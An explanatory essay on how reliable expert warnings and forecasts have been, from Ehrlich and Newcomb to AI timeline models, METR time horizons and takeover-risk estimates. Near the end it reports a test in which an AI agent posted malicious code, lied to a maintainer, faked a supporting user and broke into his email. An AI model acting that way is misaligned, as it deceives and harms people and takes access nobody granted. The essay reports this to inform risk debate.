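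Three days later Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline forward from 2029 to 2027 for replacing everything, because AI was speeding up research. Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, reported that Amazon, Apple and OpenAI were among the companies joining the National Security Agency in urging a fast move. Switching quickly to a recently weakened method still makes sense because a large quantum computer would break RSA outright. Many systems also combine an old method with a new one, so an attacker has to defeat both.

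### Why institutions could act early

Institutions acted before the machine existed, but long after Shor's proof. NIST called for new methods 22 years after the proof, whereas the Montreal Protocol came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper.

The threat was precise, which made it easier to prepare for. Shor's algorithm breaks RSA and its main alternative, elliptic-curve cryptography, but leaves many other kinds of encryption usable, so engineers could list what they had to replace. They could also test the proposed replacements against known attacks without building a quantum computer. Biologists, by contrast, have no complete list of what a mirror bacterium might do, and there is no agreed remedy for the risks of advanced AI.

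The work also needed little public support. A few browser makers and network companies changed the default settings, and most people whose traffic is now protected did nothing and probably didn't notice the change. Progress has been slower where many separate owners have to replace equipment. In the spring of 2026, two-thirds of human web traffic to Cloudflare already had the new protection, but Cloudflare was only just making it generally available for network links between company sites. Those links had lagged for years because they depend on specialised hardware from different makers.

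## Expert predictions that failed, and how to count them

People who cite history as a reason to listen to experts tend to mention Szilard, Arrhenius or Rowland. Other experts who were just as confident, and often more famous, turned out to be wrong. Some predicted disasters or benefits that never came, and others said machines were impossible shortly before someone built them.

### Ehrlich's famines

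In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich declared that the battle to feed humanity was over. He predicted in the first edition, quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026), that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. In the revised edition of 1971, he extended the period through the 1980s and predicted at least ten million deaths a year in the 1970s. According to Retro Report, Ehrlich later forecast that 65 million of the dead would be Americans.

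He started with an extrapolation. The world's population was growing by 2 percent a year, and at that rate it doubles in

ln 2 / 0.02 ≈ 35 years

This half of the argument held up fairly well. The world's population took 43 years to double, from about 3.5 billion in 1968 to 7 billion in 2011.

The other half, about food, was a judgement. Ehrlich pointed out that food production in poor countries had stopped keeping pace with population around 1958, and that bad harvests in 1965 and 1966 had wiped out a decade of gains. He did not think farmers could catch up. Some agricultural experts disagreed. Ehrlich noted that the good harvest of 1967 and new varieties of wheat and rice had made officials at the US Department of Agriculture more optimistic, but he replied that the new varieties could delay the shortfall by a decade or two at best. By 1970 India was harvesting about 20 million tonnes of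 wheat a year, up from 12 million in 1965.

Ehrlich's easiest claim to check is that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. The rate fell from roughly 13 per thousand in 1968 to about 9 in 1990. Famine deaths are harder to compare with his forecast, because he also included people who die of disease after hunger weakens them. But estimates put total famine deaths in the 1970s at a few million.

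This warning reached the public easily. The Conversation's *A long fuse* reports that the book sold more than two million copies and that Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than 20 times. He wanted compulsory population control if voluntary methods failed. In 1976 and 1977 the Indian government sterilised about eight million people, many of them under pressure. The government had its own reasons, and foreign lenders had urged it to slow population growth, but warnings like Ehrlich's made such a programme easier to defend.

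Ehrlich died in March 2026. The Genetic Literacy Project objected to the New York Times calling his predictions "premature", and it was right on this point. A forecast with a date fails if the event hasn't happened by then. Calling the forecast premature removes the date, so nobody can ever prove it wrong.

### Drexler's replicators

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If an assembler took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, there would be 2³⁶, or more than 68 billion, after ten hours. Assemblers that escaped and could feed on ordinary matter might consume every living thing on Earth. Drexler gave no date for this disaster, which became famous as "grey goo".

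Drexler's doubling arithmetic was correct, as Szilard's had been for the chain reaction, but it gave no reason to think that anyone could build the machine. The Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that mechanical fingers would be too fat to handle single atoms and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers and that living cells already assemble molecules without them, but the two never settled the argument.

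In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued instead that molecular manufacturing did not need free-living machines that copy themselves, because a fixed factory could do the same work. Somebody could still build a runaway replicator, but only deliberately, with great difficulty and for little gain. They now worried more about new weapons. The original warning rested on the mistaken assumption that a useful machine would also be able to replicate out of control. Nobody has shown that a runaway replicator is impossible, so the warning is unsupported rather than refuted. Scientists who warn about mirror bacteria have a stronger starting point, since ordinary bacteria already live and multiply in the wild.

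### Cheap electricity and early fusion

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". His defenders later said that he meant fusion, then a secret programme. In *Too Cheap to Meter*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian Thomas Wellock found nothing in Strauss's papers to support this claim. A few days after the speech, a radio interviewer asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles" (fission reactors), and he repeated the prediction.

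Strauss, a former banker, had told the science writers that he was speaking for himself, and he offered no calculation. IEER's *Atomic Myths, Radioactive Realities*, which is critical of nuclear power, says that several government and company studies had already concluded that it would not be cheap. Strauss mistakenly treated cheap fuel as if it meant cheap electricity. By IEER's figures, free fuel would only reduce a $10 household bill to $8.50. The president of a Cleveland power company made much the same point at the time and called the prediction "a myth".

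In the same speech, Strauss predicted that the next generation would know of great famines only from history. He had no calculation to support that either, but his prediction was closer to the truth than Ehrlich's 14 years later.

Strauss was much more careful about fusion. In August 1955 he called it a "very" long-range prospect, emphasizing the "very". That month the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference in Geneva, predicted that people would control fusion energy within two decades. The British engineer John Lawson had just derived how hot and dense a reactor's fuel must be and how long it must stay that way. Physicists still use his result, but it didn't indicate how many years it would take to reach those conditions.

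In January 1958 British scientists announced that their ZETA machine had probably achieved fusion, and their director, John Cockcroft, said he was 90 percent certain. Within months they found that the neutrons they had detected came from a different process. Holding the fuel in place was the difficult step, because hot gas escaped from magnetic fields much faster than the early designers had hoped. In 1975, at the end of the two decades in Bhabha's prediction, no machine was close to producing more energy than it used.

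### Newcomb on flying machines

The astronomer Simon Newcomb, one of the most distinguished scientists in America, wrongly concluded in *Is the Airship Coming?* (September 1901) that a flying machine able to carry even one man would require "some new metal or some new force".

His main argument came from geometry. If an inventor doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight increases eightfold but the area of its wings only fourfold. A newspaper summary of a later article, *The Prospects for Flying*, gives his example of a machine that fits in a matchbox and can carry a button. Suppose that the machine weighs half as much as the button, so that its wings support a total of 1.5 buttons:

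| Size | Weight the wings support | Weight of the machine | Load it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 buttons | 0.5 | 1 button |
| Doubled | 6 | 4 | 2 buttons |
| Doubled again | 24 | 32 | Cannot fly |

The geometry is correct, but a wing's lift also increases with the square of its speed, and the example keeps the speed fixed. A machine of twice the size can support itself by flying about 1.4 times as fast. It then needs more power per pound, so whether it can fly depends on how light an engine can be, and Newcomb gave no figure for that. The lightest steam engines of 1890 weighed about 60 pounds per horsepower. The petrol engine that the Wright brothers built in 1903 weighed about 15. In the mailing-list post *Re: Newcomb's paper*, Beaty (1999) recalled reading an analysis that found this to be Newcomb's main error.

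Other experts contradicted Newcomb at the time. In 1901 he expected the first successful flying machine to carry nothing heavier than an insect. But in 1896 Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown an unmanned steam-powered model weighing about 25 pounds for more than half a mile. Langley wrote in *The Langley Aerodrome* that he had already obtained the mechanical power to fly. *The Wright Brothers* quotes Wilbur Wright telling engineers in Chicago, in the same month as Newcomb's article, that the problems of wings and engines were partly solved. The other problem on his list was balancing and steering.

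Newcomb repeated his doubts on 22 October 1903. *The Achievement of Flight* opens with the telegram Orville Wright sent his father eight weeks later, reporting four successful flights that morning. In 1906, after the Wrights had flown 24 miles without landing, Newcomb still thought he had virtually proved long-distance flight impossible with known materials and engines.

Newcomb had some reason to be tired of enthusiasts. People had been trying to fly since at least the 1500s, according to Bain Capital Ventures' *The Most Valuable Takeaways for AI From the Manhattan Project*, and some commentators before 1800 thought human flight was so urgent a danger that the state should control all flying machines. Newcomb still left open the possibility of flight in the future. Today in Science History quotes him in 1903 predicting that the twentieth century would probably discover natural forces that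 could carry people between continents faster than any bird.

### The millennium bug

The warning about the year 2000 is harder to judge. Many programs stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they would read "00" as 1900. The mechanism was not in dispute, and anyone could test a computer by setting its clock forward, but nobody could calculate how many systems would fail at once or whether the failures would spread from one company to another.

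Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion on Y2K repairs. Only scattered faults occurred in the new year. A system that processed images from American spy satellites broke down for a few days, and a laboratory in Sheffield gave about 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome test results.

The economist John Quiggin argued that much of the spending on Y2K repairs was unnecessary. Italy and South Korea had prepared much less than the United States or Australia, as had many small businesses everywhere, yet they had little trouble. Defenders of the repairs reply that latecomers used software that other people had already fixed, and that they had fewer old, custom-written programs. The comparison suggests that organisations overspent on checking minor systems, which they could have fixed after a failure, but it is much weaker evidence that a bank could safely have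 left its account systems unrepaired. The predictions of general collapse were probably wrong, even though the bug was real.

### How memory distorts the record

Suppose experts issue 100 warnings, of which 20 are right. If people remember 90 percent of the right ones and 10 percent of the wrong ones, they will remember 18 right and 8 wrong:

18 / (18 + 8) = 69 percent

People can use true stories to support wrong estimates of how often experts are right. If experts issue 100 warnings and 20 prove right, someone who remembers mostly the right ones will think experts are right two times in three. A critic who remembers 90 percent of the wrong warnings and 10 percent of the right ones will recall 72 failures and 2 successes, and conclude that experts are right about 3 percent of the time.

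Denials are also subject to a selection effect. People quote Newcomb on flight and Rutherford on atomic energy because both were so wrong. In his 1901 article, Newcomb also described a Congress-funded attempt to make rain over Texas by exploding dynamite in the air. The scientists who called it absurd were right, but enthusiasts ridiculed them at the time and hardly anyone remembers them now.

A fair count needs a list of predictions chosen without regard to how they turned out. The sociologist Allan Mazur came fairly close to having one. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, explains that he took 31 public controversies about health and technology between 1948 and 1971, which another researcher had collected in the 1970s. He judged the warnings using another generation of evidence and found that 18 were valid and 13 were not. But his list leaves out warnings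 that never became controversies.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner compiled 88 cases in which somebody had claimed that regulators acted against a danger that did not exist. They found the cases by interviewing experts and searching the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares". Their study is a chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), which deals mostly with warnings that governments ignored.

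A case counted as a genuine false positive only if it met two conditions. The authorities must have taken regulatory action, and later evidence must have shown with at least "high confidence", which starts at 67 percent, that the suspected risk was not there. To decide, Hansen and Tickner relied on reviews by international bodies where these existed, then on national reviews, then on journal articles. Their list of cases breaks down as follows:

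| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Scientists have not settled the question | 32 |
| Nobody regulated the activity | 11 |
| The critics ignored other risks of the activity | 7 |
| Reducing the risk could create a different one | 6 |
| Genuine false positive | 4 |

The 88 alleged false alarms included global warming and the destruction of the ozone layer, which Hansen and Tickner classed as real risks.

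They concluded that fear of false positives is misplaced, but their figure of four in 88 does not measure how often warnings turn out to be false. Their cases came from complaints about regulation, and more than a third remain undecided. They also excluded false alarms that governments did not act on. For example, the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was wrong and led many British parents to refuse the vaccine, but it does not count as a false positive because no government stopped vaccinating children in response.

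If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, then 15 of the 43 warnings that can be counted as right or wrong were wrong. That is 35 percent, not far from Mazur's 42 percent. The true share for this list is probably lower, because one of the 11 alarms concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive that did injure women.

The study may also contain errors in the other direction. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version for calling risks real when nobody had demonstrated harm, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. The table classes the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although food regulators generally consider it safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and printed the whole list so that others could try.

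One of their four false positives shows the harm a false alarm can do. In January 1976 a new strain of flu, similar to the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. Experts theorized that major epidemics came every 11 years, because there had been outbreaks in 1946, 1957 and 1968. That pattern pointed to 1979, but officials feared an epidemic in the coming winter. One government adviser suggested making a vaccine and storing it until the danger became clearer. The committee never properly discussed the idea, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the entire country.

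About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials suspended the programme because of a rare nerve disease. The disease affected one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The flu epidemic never came. The government spent over $100 million on the programme and probably about as much again on the lawsuits. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision was defensible given what officials knew. However, British researchers had already given the virus to six volunteers, who had minor symptoms at worst, and officials could have stored the vaccine in case they needed it later.

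### A search for early action

None of these counts covers warnings like Szilard's, about a danger unlike any before it. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) looked for cases where someone acted on such a danger at least 15 years ahead, while leading scientists were not very worried. The prediction also had to be complicated, the remedy had to have few other uses, and the effort had to be a single attempt with little feedback along the way.

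The four examples listed are Szilard's secret patent, his later campaign for secrecy, his letter to Roosevelt with Einstein, and H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs. All four concern one technology, and three involve the same man. The letter came only six years before the bomb, and Wells may have meant his book only as fiction. We can't tell from this list whether such efforts usually fail or whether people rarely make them. More recent cases fit only in part. Biologists are acting early on mirror bacteria, but there the leading scientists are themselves raising the alarm.

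### How well experts forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided selection effects by collecting forecasts before the outcomes were known. Starting in the 1980s, he asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics to estimate the probabilities of future events, and by 2003 he had more than 80,000 estimates. On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Those whom journalists quoted often were less accurate than the others. Experts who combined many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big idea, as Ehrlich did with population.

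Tetlock later helped run a forecasting tournament for American intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015, and found that some volunteers forecast well year after year. Most of the tournament's questions had answers within about a year, so the results are little evidence of how well people can forecast 2050. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues checked forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, some of them for 25 years ahead. Specialists had beaten generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

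Technology forecasts show a similar weakness in unaided judgement. In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues compared experts' predictions of the 2019 costs of solar panels and other energy technologies with those of simple statistical models. The models were more accurate, though both methods usually underestimated how fast the technologies would improve. Ehrlich's extrapolation of population was likewise much more accurate than his judgement about food.

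### Signs that were visible at the time

Mazur looked for features that readers in the 1950s and 1960s could have used to judge which warnings to believe. Valid warnings more often came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government official or a campaign group. They were also more likely to appear on their own than in the middle of other health scares. The amount of hype made no difference. Ehrlich worked at Stanford, but he issued his warning in a popular book published with the Sierra Club, an environmental campaign group, so Mazur's rule would have counted against him. It would also have counted against Rachel Carson, who wrote as a journalist and was right that the insecticide DDT was harming wildlife.

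The content of a warning may be a better guide than its source, and an obvious check is whether the warning was derived from measured constants. Newcomb's argument looked like a derivation because he used exact geometry and drew a firm conclusion, but he never stated how much he thought an engine must weigh, so Langley had no figure to correct. Frisch and Peierls wrote down a value for every quantity that mattered, which let James Chadwick spot their worst error.

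The prediction that an atomic bomb was possible also had stronger independent support than Ehrlich's famine forecast. British, American and Soviet physicists all reached that conclusion, and the British had made new measurements. William and Paul Paddock had published a forecast similar to Ehrlich's in *Famine 1975!* a year before his book. But they used the same harvests and the same assumption about farmers, so their agreement added little evidence.

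Requiring predictions to state a mechanism rules out very few bad ones. Ehrlich, Drexler and Newcomb each gave a mechanism, and only Strauss did not. A more useful test is whether anyone has observed each step of the mechanism. By 1941 physicists had split uranium, counted the neutrons and separated tiny samples of uranium-235, but nobody has seen one of Drexler's assemblers copy itself.

The most informative sign in these cases is a prediction that people can check long before the main event. For the bomb, this was the fission cross-section, which physicists at Liverpool measured before anyone started building one. Ehrlich wrote that the next nine years would probably show whether he was right. They showed he was wrong, and India's harvests were already evidence against his prediction when he revised the book. Langley's model had disproved Newcomb's prediction about insects five years before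 Newcomb made it.

Anyone who applied these tests would have rejected Szilard in 1934 but favoured the MAUD report in 1941, still four years before Hiroshima.

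## How forecasts of AI progress were made and how accurate they were

Like Szilard in 1934, the first scientists to argue that machines would surpass people could not calculate when it would happen. In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, the mathematician Alan Turing gave no date, but said that once machines had begun to think they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

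Turing had made a narrower prediction the year before. He thought that in about 50 years a computer with a billion bits of memory would imitate a person in typed conversation well enough that an average questioner would have at most a 70 percent chance of identifying it after five minutes. Home computers had roughly that much memory by 2000, but no program conversed that well until the 2020s. Like Ehrlich, Turing correctly predicted the growth of a steadily increasing quantity, in his case computer memory, but misjudged what would follow from it.

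In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), based a warning on a program that had learned to beat its author at draughts. He said that a machine much faster than people could do harm before anyone intervened, so its makers should be sure they had given it "the purpose which we really desire". Five years later the statistician I. J. Good argued that, because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a still better machine. That machine could do the same, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion". Good thought someone would probably build the first machine to surpass people in this way before 2000. He was wrong about the date, but neither his argument nor Wiener's depends on a date.

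Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. He had helped write programs that proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles, and he expected similar methods to work for all other human work. He had no measured trend to support the 20-year figure. In 1985, computers still could not do most of what a secretary or a plasterer does.

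### Computing power and the brain

Later forecasters started from hardware, because engineers had decades of data on how fast it improved. In 1998 Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match the brain:

1. The retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
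2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to do this once for one point. Matching the retina therefore takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴.

Moravec extended the trend in the speed of cheap computers and expected them to reach this speed in the 2020s. As he predicted, graphics cards for home computers passed 10¹⁴ simple operations per second around 2020. But a fast computer is useful only after someone programs or trains it. Training GPT-4 took around 10²⁵ operations, which would take a machine running at Moravec's speed about 3,000 years.

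Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, also reasoned from the growth of computing. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was again keeping his forecast for human-level AI, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average. Most researchers at the time expected it much later. His average date is still in the future, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the amount of computation needed to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She used several reference points from biology. At the low end, a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 30 years, or 10⁹ seconds, performs 10²⁴ in total. At the high end, she estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹. She weighted the reference points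 by judgement and projected falling computing prices, better algorithms and rising budgets. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050, which she moved to about 2040 two years later.

She badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months. Over six years, halving every two and a half years cuts the computing needed by a factor of about 5, while halving every eight months cuts it by a factor of about 500. A reader quoted in *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* used to suspect that such forecasters leaned towards early dates because they hoped to live to see AGI, but now thinks that the bias ran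 the other way and that guessing at forecasters' motives is a misleading way to correct their numbers.

Even with the right inputs, Cotra's model could only predict when somebody could afford the training. She had to assume that the training would work and that the resulting system would transform the economy.

### What scaling laws predict

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, measured the scaling law for language models. When other things did not hold the models back, the error was proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the training compute. For ten times the compute,

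10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89

so the error falls by about 11 percent. Halving the error takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. At the growth rate Aschenbrenner used, a factor of ten every two years, that would take 12 years.

Such curves have predicted error very well. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Advice based on the curves has been less reliable. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to train larger models. In 2022, a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann found that developers should increase the amount of training text at the same rate as model size, and that many existing models were far too large for the amount of text they had been trained on.

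Nobody can tell from an 11 percent drop in error which new tasks a model will be able to do. OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on some programming problems, but said other abilities remained hard to forecast. Forecasting lost jobs or new weapons requires further assumptions about prices, laws and how people will choose to use the model, none of which are part of the scaling law.

### A date for month-long tasks

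*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced time horizons. It found that the 50 percent horizon, meaning how long a person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) revised the doubling time to 196.5 days for the whole period, but only about 131 days for models released since 2023. In November, METR added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

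These figures give a date for tasks that take a month:

1. A working week is about 40 hours and a working month about 167, which is 4.2 times as long.
2. Reaching 4.2 times the length takes log₂ 4.2, or about 2.1, doublings.
3. At 3.6 months each, they take about seven and a half months. Counting from 20 November 2026, when METR published the update, the date is early July 2027.

With the older seven-month doubling time, the date moves to about the start of February 2028. An error in the starting value makes less difference. The factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the human times would make the July date a little over four months earlier or later. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent and make the date one or two months earlier. But if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, the doubling time itself could be wrong,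 and ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

The analysis has also become more fragile as models have solved most of the older tasks. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing one modelling mistake had cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed those of earlier models less.

A month-long horizon would not mean that AI could replace an employee for a month. A 50 percent horizon is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also likens its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. An experienced employee who knew it might finish a task rated at a month in much less time. According to Transformer's *Against the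 METR graph*, people who share the chart often imply or say that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

Some of the new tasks in November tested judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming and mathematics problems because a computer can check the answers, but it takes months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

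*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based horizons with data on the work that staff at OpenAI and Google give to AI. METR had not tested all the models, so Naam estimated their horizons from an index of other benchmarks. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend implied.

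For the most capable models of 1 September, Naam's benchmark-based estimate was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon, which works out at about 12 minutes at an 80 percent success rate. Part of this gap may come from the tasks, because employees sometimes ask for things that are vague or impossible. If more than a fifth of requests are impossible, even a perfect system can't succeed 80 percent of the time. A working month is more than 800 times as long as 12 minutes, so reaching it would take 9.7 doublings. If the internal horizon grew as fast as METR's, that would take about three years, until the second half of 2029. If Naam is right about the slower growth, it would take longer.

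### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. In 2023, 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences took part. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. When the question was instead about machines being able to fully automate every occupation, the 50 percent date was 2116. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably automate every occupation, so the 69-year difference mostly reflects how the questions were worded.

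How researchers combine survey answers also affects the result. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each person gives a few pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts must then fit a curve to each person's answers and merge the curves, and both steps require judgement.

The surveys have already been wrong about one large event. In December 2024 more than 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow.

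Superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting contests such as Philip Tetlock's, underestimated AI's progress in mathematics more than AI specialists did. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while AI specialists gave it an 8.6 percent chance. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

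### Todd's review of recent forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and concluded that superforecasters and the public had been furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Many of the forecasts come from a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys.

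| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters: 80 percent time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters: share of work tasks that AI assists by the end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |

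Todd had been more optimistic about FrontierMath than most people, and he gives two reasons why his forecast was so far off. Progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. When progress is steady, a rise from 2 to 4 percent can reflect as much improvement as a rise from 10 to 20, so a model that still fails almost every problem may need only a few more improvements of that size to pass.

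Forecasters who followed the benchmarks closely could do well over a single year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The same forecasters were about 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon in 2026 was 24 hours, with only a 20 percent chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, but it had reached about 40 hours by November.

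Company leaders' forecasts look worse when judged by their dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted one success among five settled predictions. The four failures included predictions by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would write 90 percent of code, by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Todd found that when leaders said something would happen in six months, it tended to take between six and 18 months. He treats a forecast that comes true a year late as a near miss, while the ledger counts it as a failure. The ledger also tracks the most prominent predictions, which are probably not typical.

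Detailed scenarios have been more accurate than their reputation suggests. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year story that ended in 2026 with capable AI assistants in everyday use, and he has since graded it in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. One of his errors was to expect AI to match human experts at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but a Meta system was already playing at a high human level in 2022. In his later scenario, *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research and escapes control, and the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion a year at that time. Todd reports that events overall have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

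Aschenbrenner's forecasts that can now be checked were also fairly close. In June 2024 he noted that OpenAI's revenue was doubling every six months and expected it to reach about $10 billion a year by late 2024 or early 2025. OpenAI reached that in June 2025. Extending the same trend, he thought a large technology company might earn $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned that much, but neither did alone. His forecast that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 is not yet settled.

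These forecasts cover a short period in which progress kept speeding up. Nearly all of them were too low for the same reason, so they are closer to one mistake than to dozens of independent ones. Anyone who habitually expects fast progress would have forecast well since 2024, just as habitual sceptics would have forecast better than Simon and Good. Critics have also been wrong. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the recent advances in mathematics, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

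Forecasters underestimated what AI could do but were more accurate about its effect on the wider economy. Todd and most others predicted that AI would not have a large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it has not.

### Loss of control or normal technology

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training chatbots on people's ratings, gave three lectures in Toronto. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and make the important decisions, and people can no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the American military. He thinks the chance of this within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues at full speed.

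A week later Christiano told an interviewer that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. At a steady 10 percent a year, the risk over three years would be

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 percent

so a coin flip implies that the danger grows or that companies take few precautions. Christiano expects both to matter. He said that much of the risk lies beyond the first year, and that it would be significantly above 10 percent even in that year if developers raced ahead. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that he sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

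Christiano's main reason is that training rewards a model for getting a high score, which is different from helping people. He described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a public site to complete a challenge. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the agent then lied to the person who maintained the code, created a false user to vouch for it and broke into the maintainer's email. The agent pursued the goal it had been given in ways nobody wanted, which is the kind of behaviour Wiener warned about. The incident doesn't show that an AI would try to keep power for its own sake.

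The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton argued that there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. He compared people supervising a more intelligent AI to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult. The analogy makes the worry easy to understand, but it doesn't show how likely people are to lose control.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with both men about what kind of technology AI is. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared it to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without acting independently. They argued that new methods spread only as fast as companies reorganise, regulators approve and workers learn, and that people can decide at each stage how much control to hand over. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025),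 they added that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

The evidence for their view that change takes time is mixed. AI has had no large effect on employment, which fits the view, but AI revenue and use at work have both grown faster than most forecasters expected. The Claude agent also took access that nobody had decided to give it, so slow adoption is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

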